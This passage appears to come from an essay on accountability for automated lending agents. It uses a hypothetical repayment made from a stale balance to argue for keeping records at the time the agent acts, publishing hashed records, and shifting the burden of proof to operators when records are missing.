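| Action | What the agent intended, what it actually did and any limit that changed it | Did the agent carry out its own decision? |

Suppose a borrower complains that an agent took 1,050 dollars needed for rent. According to the records, the predicted chance of liquidation was 39%, above the 31% threshold, so the forecast justified a repayment. The borrower had allowed payments of up to 1,500 dollars a week, as long as 2,000 dollars stayed in savings. The agent used a two-day-old balance of 3,400 dollars, but the account held only 2,600, so the repayment left 1,550 dollars, less than the required minimum. The operator should pay for this error of execution. If the operator had not kept a record of the old balance, the agent might have appeared to ignore the borrower's limit,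 and engineers would have looked for the fault in the wrong place.

The operator has to save the records at the time the agent acts, because an explanation that a language model writes a month later may sound convincing without describing how the agent reached its decision. The operator should also record cases where the agent considered an account and took no action, because a customer who lost a home may ask why they got no help.

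A public blockchain preserves part of this evidence automatically. After the March incident, anyone could see the new price cap and the liquidations, but not the off-chain code that had chosen the values. An operator could provide the missing evidence without publishing private data by giving each account holder, at the time, a copy of their own records. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code that would no longer match if someone later altered the record.

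When records are missing, courts and regulators should presume that the agent made the error the customer alleges until the operator produces evidence that it did not. If the customer had to prove the error without records, an operator could protect itself by not keeping any.
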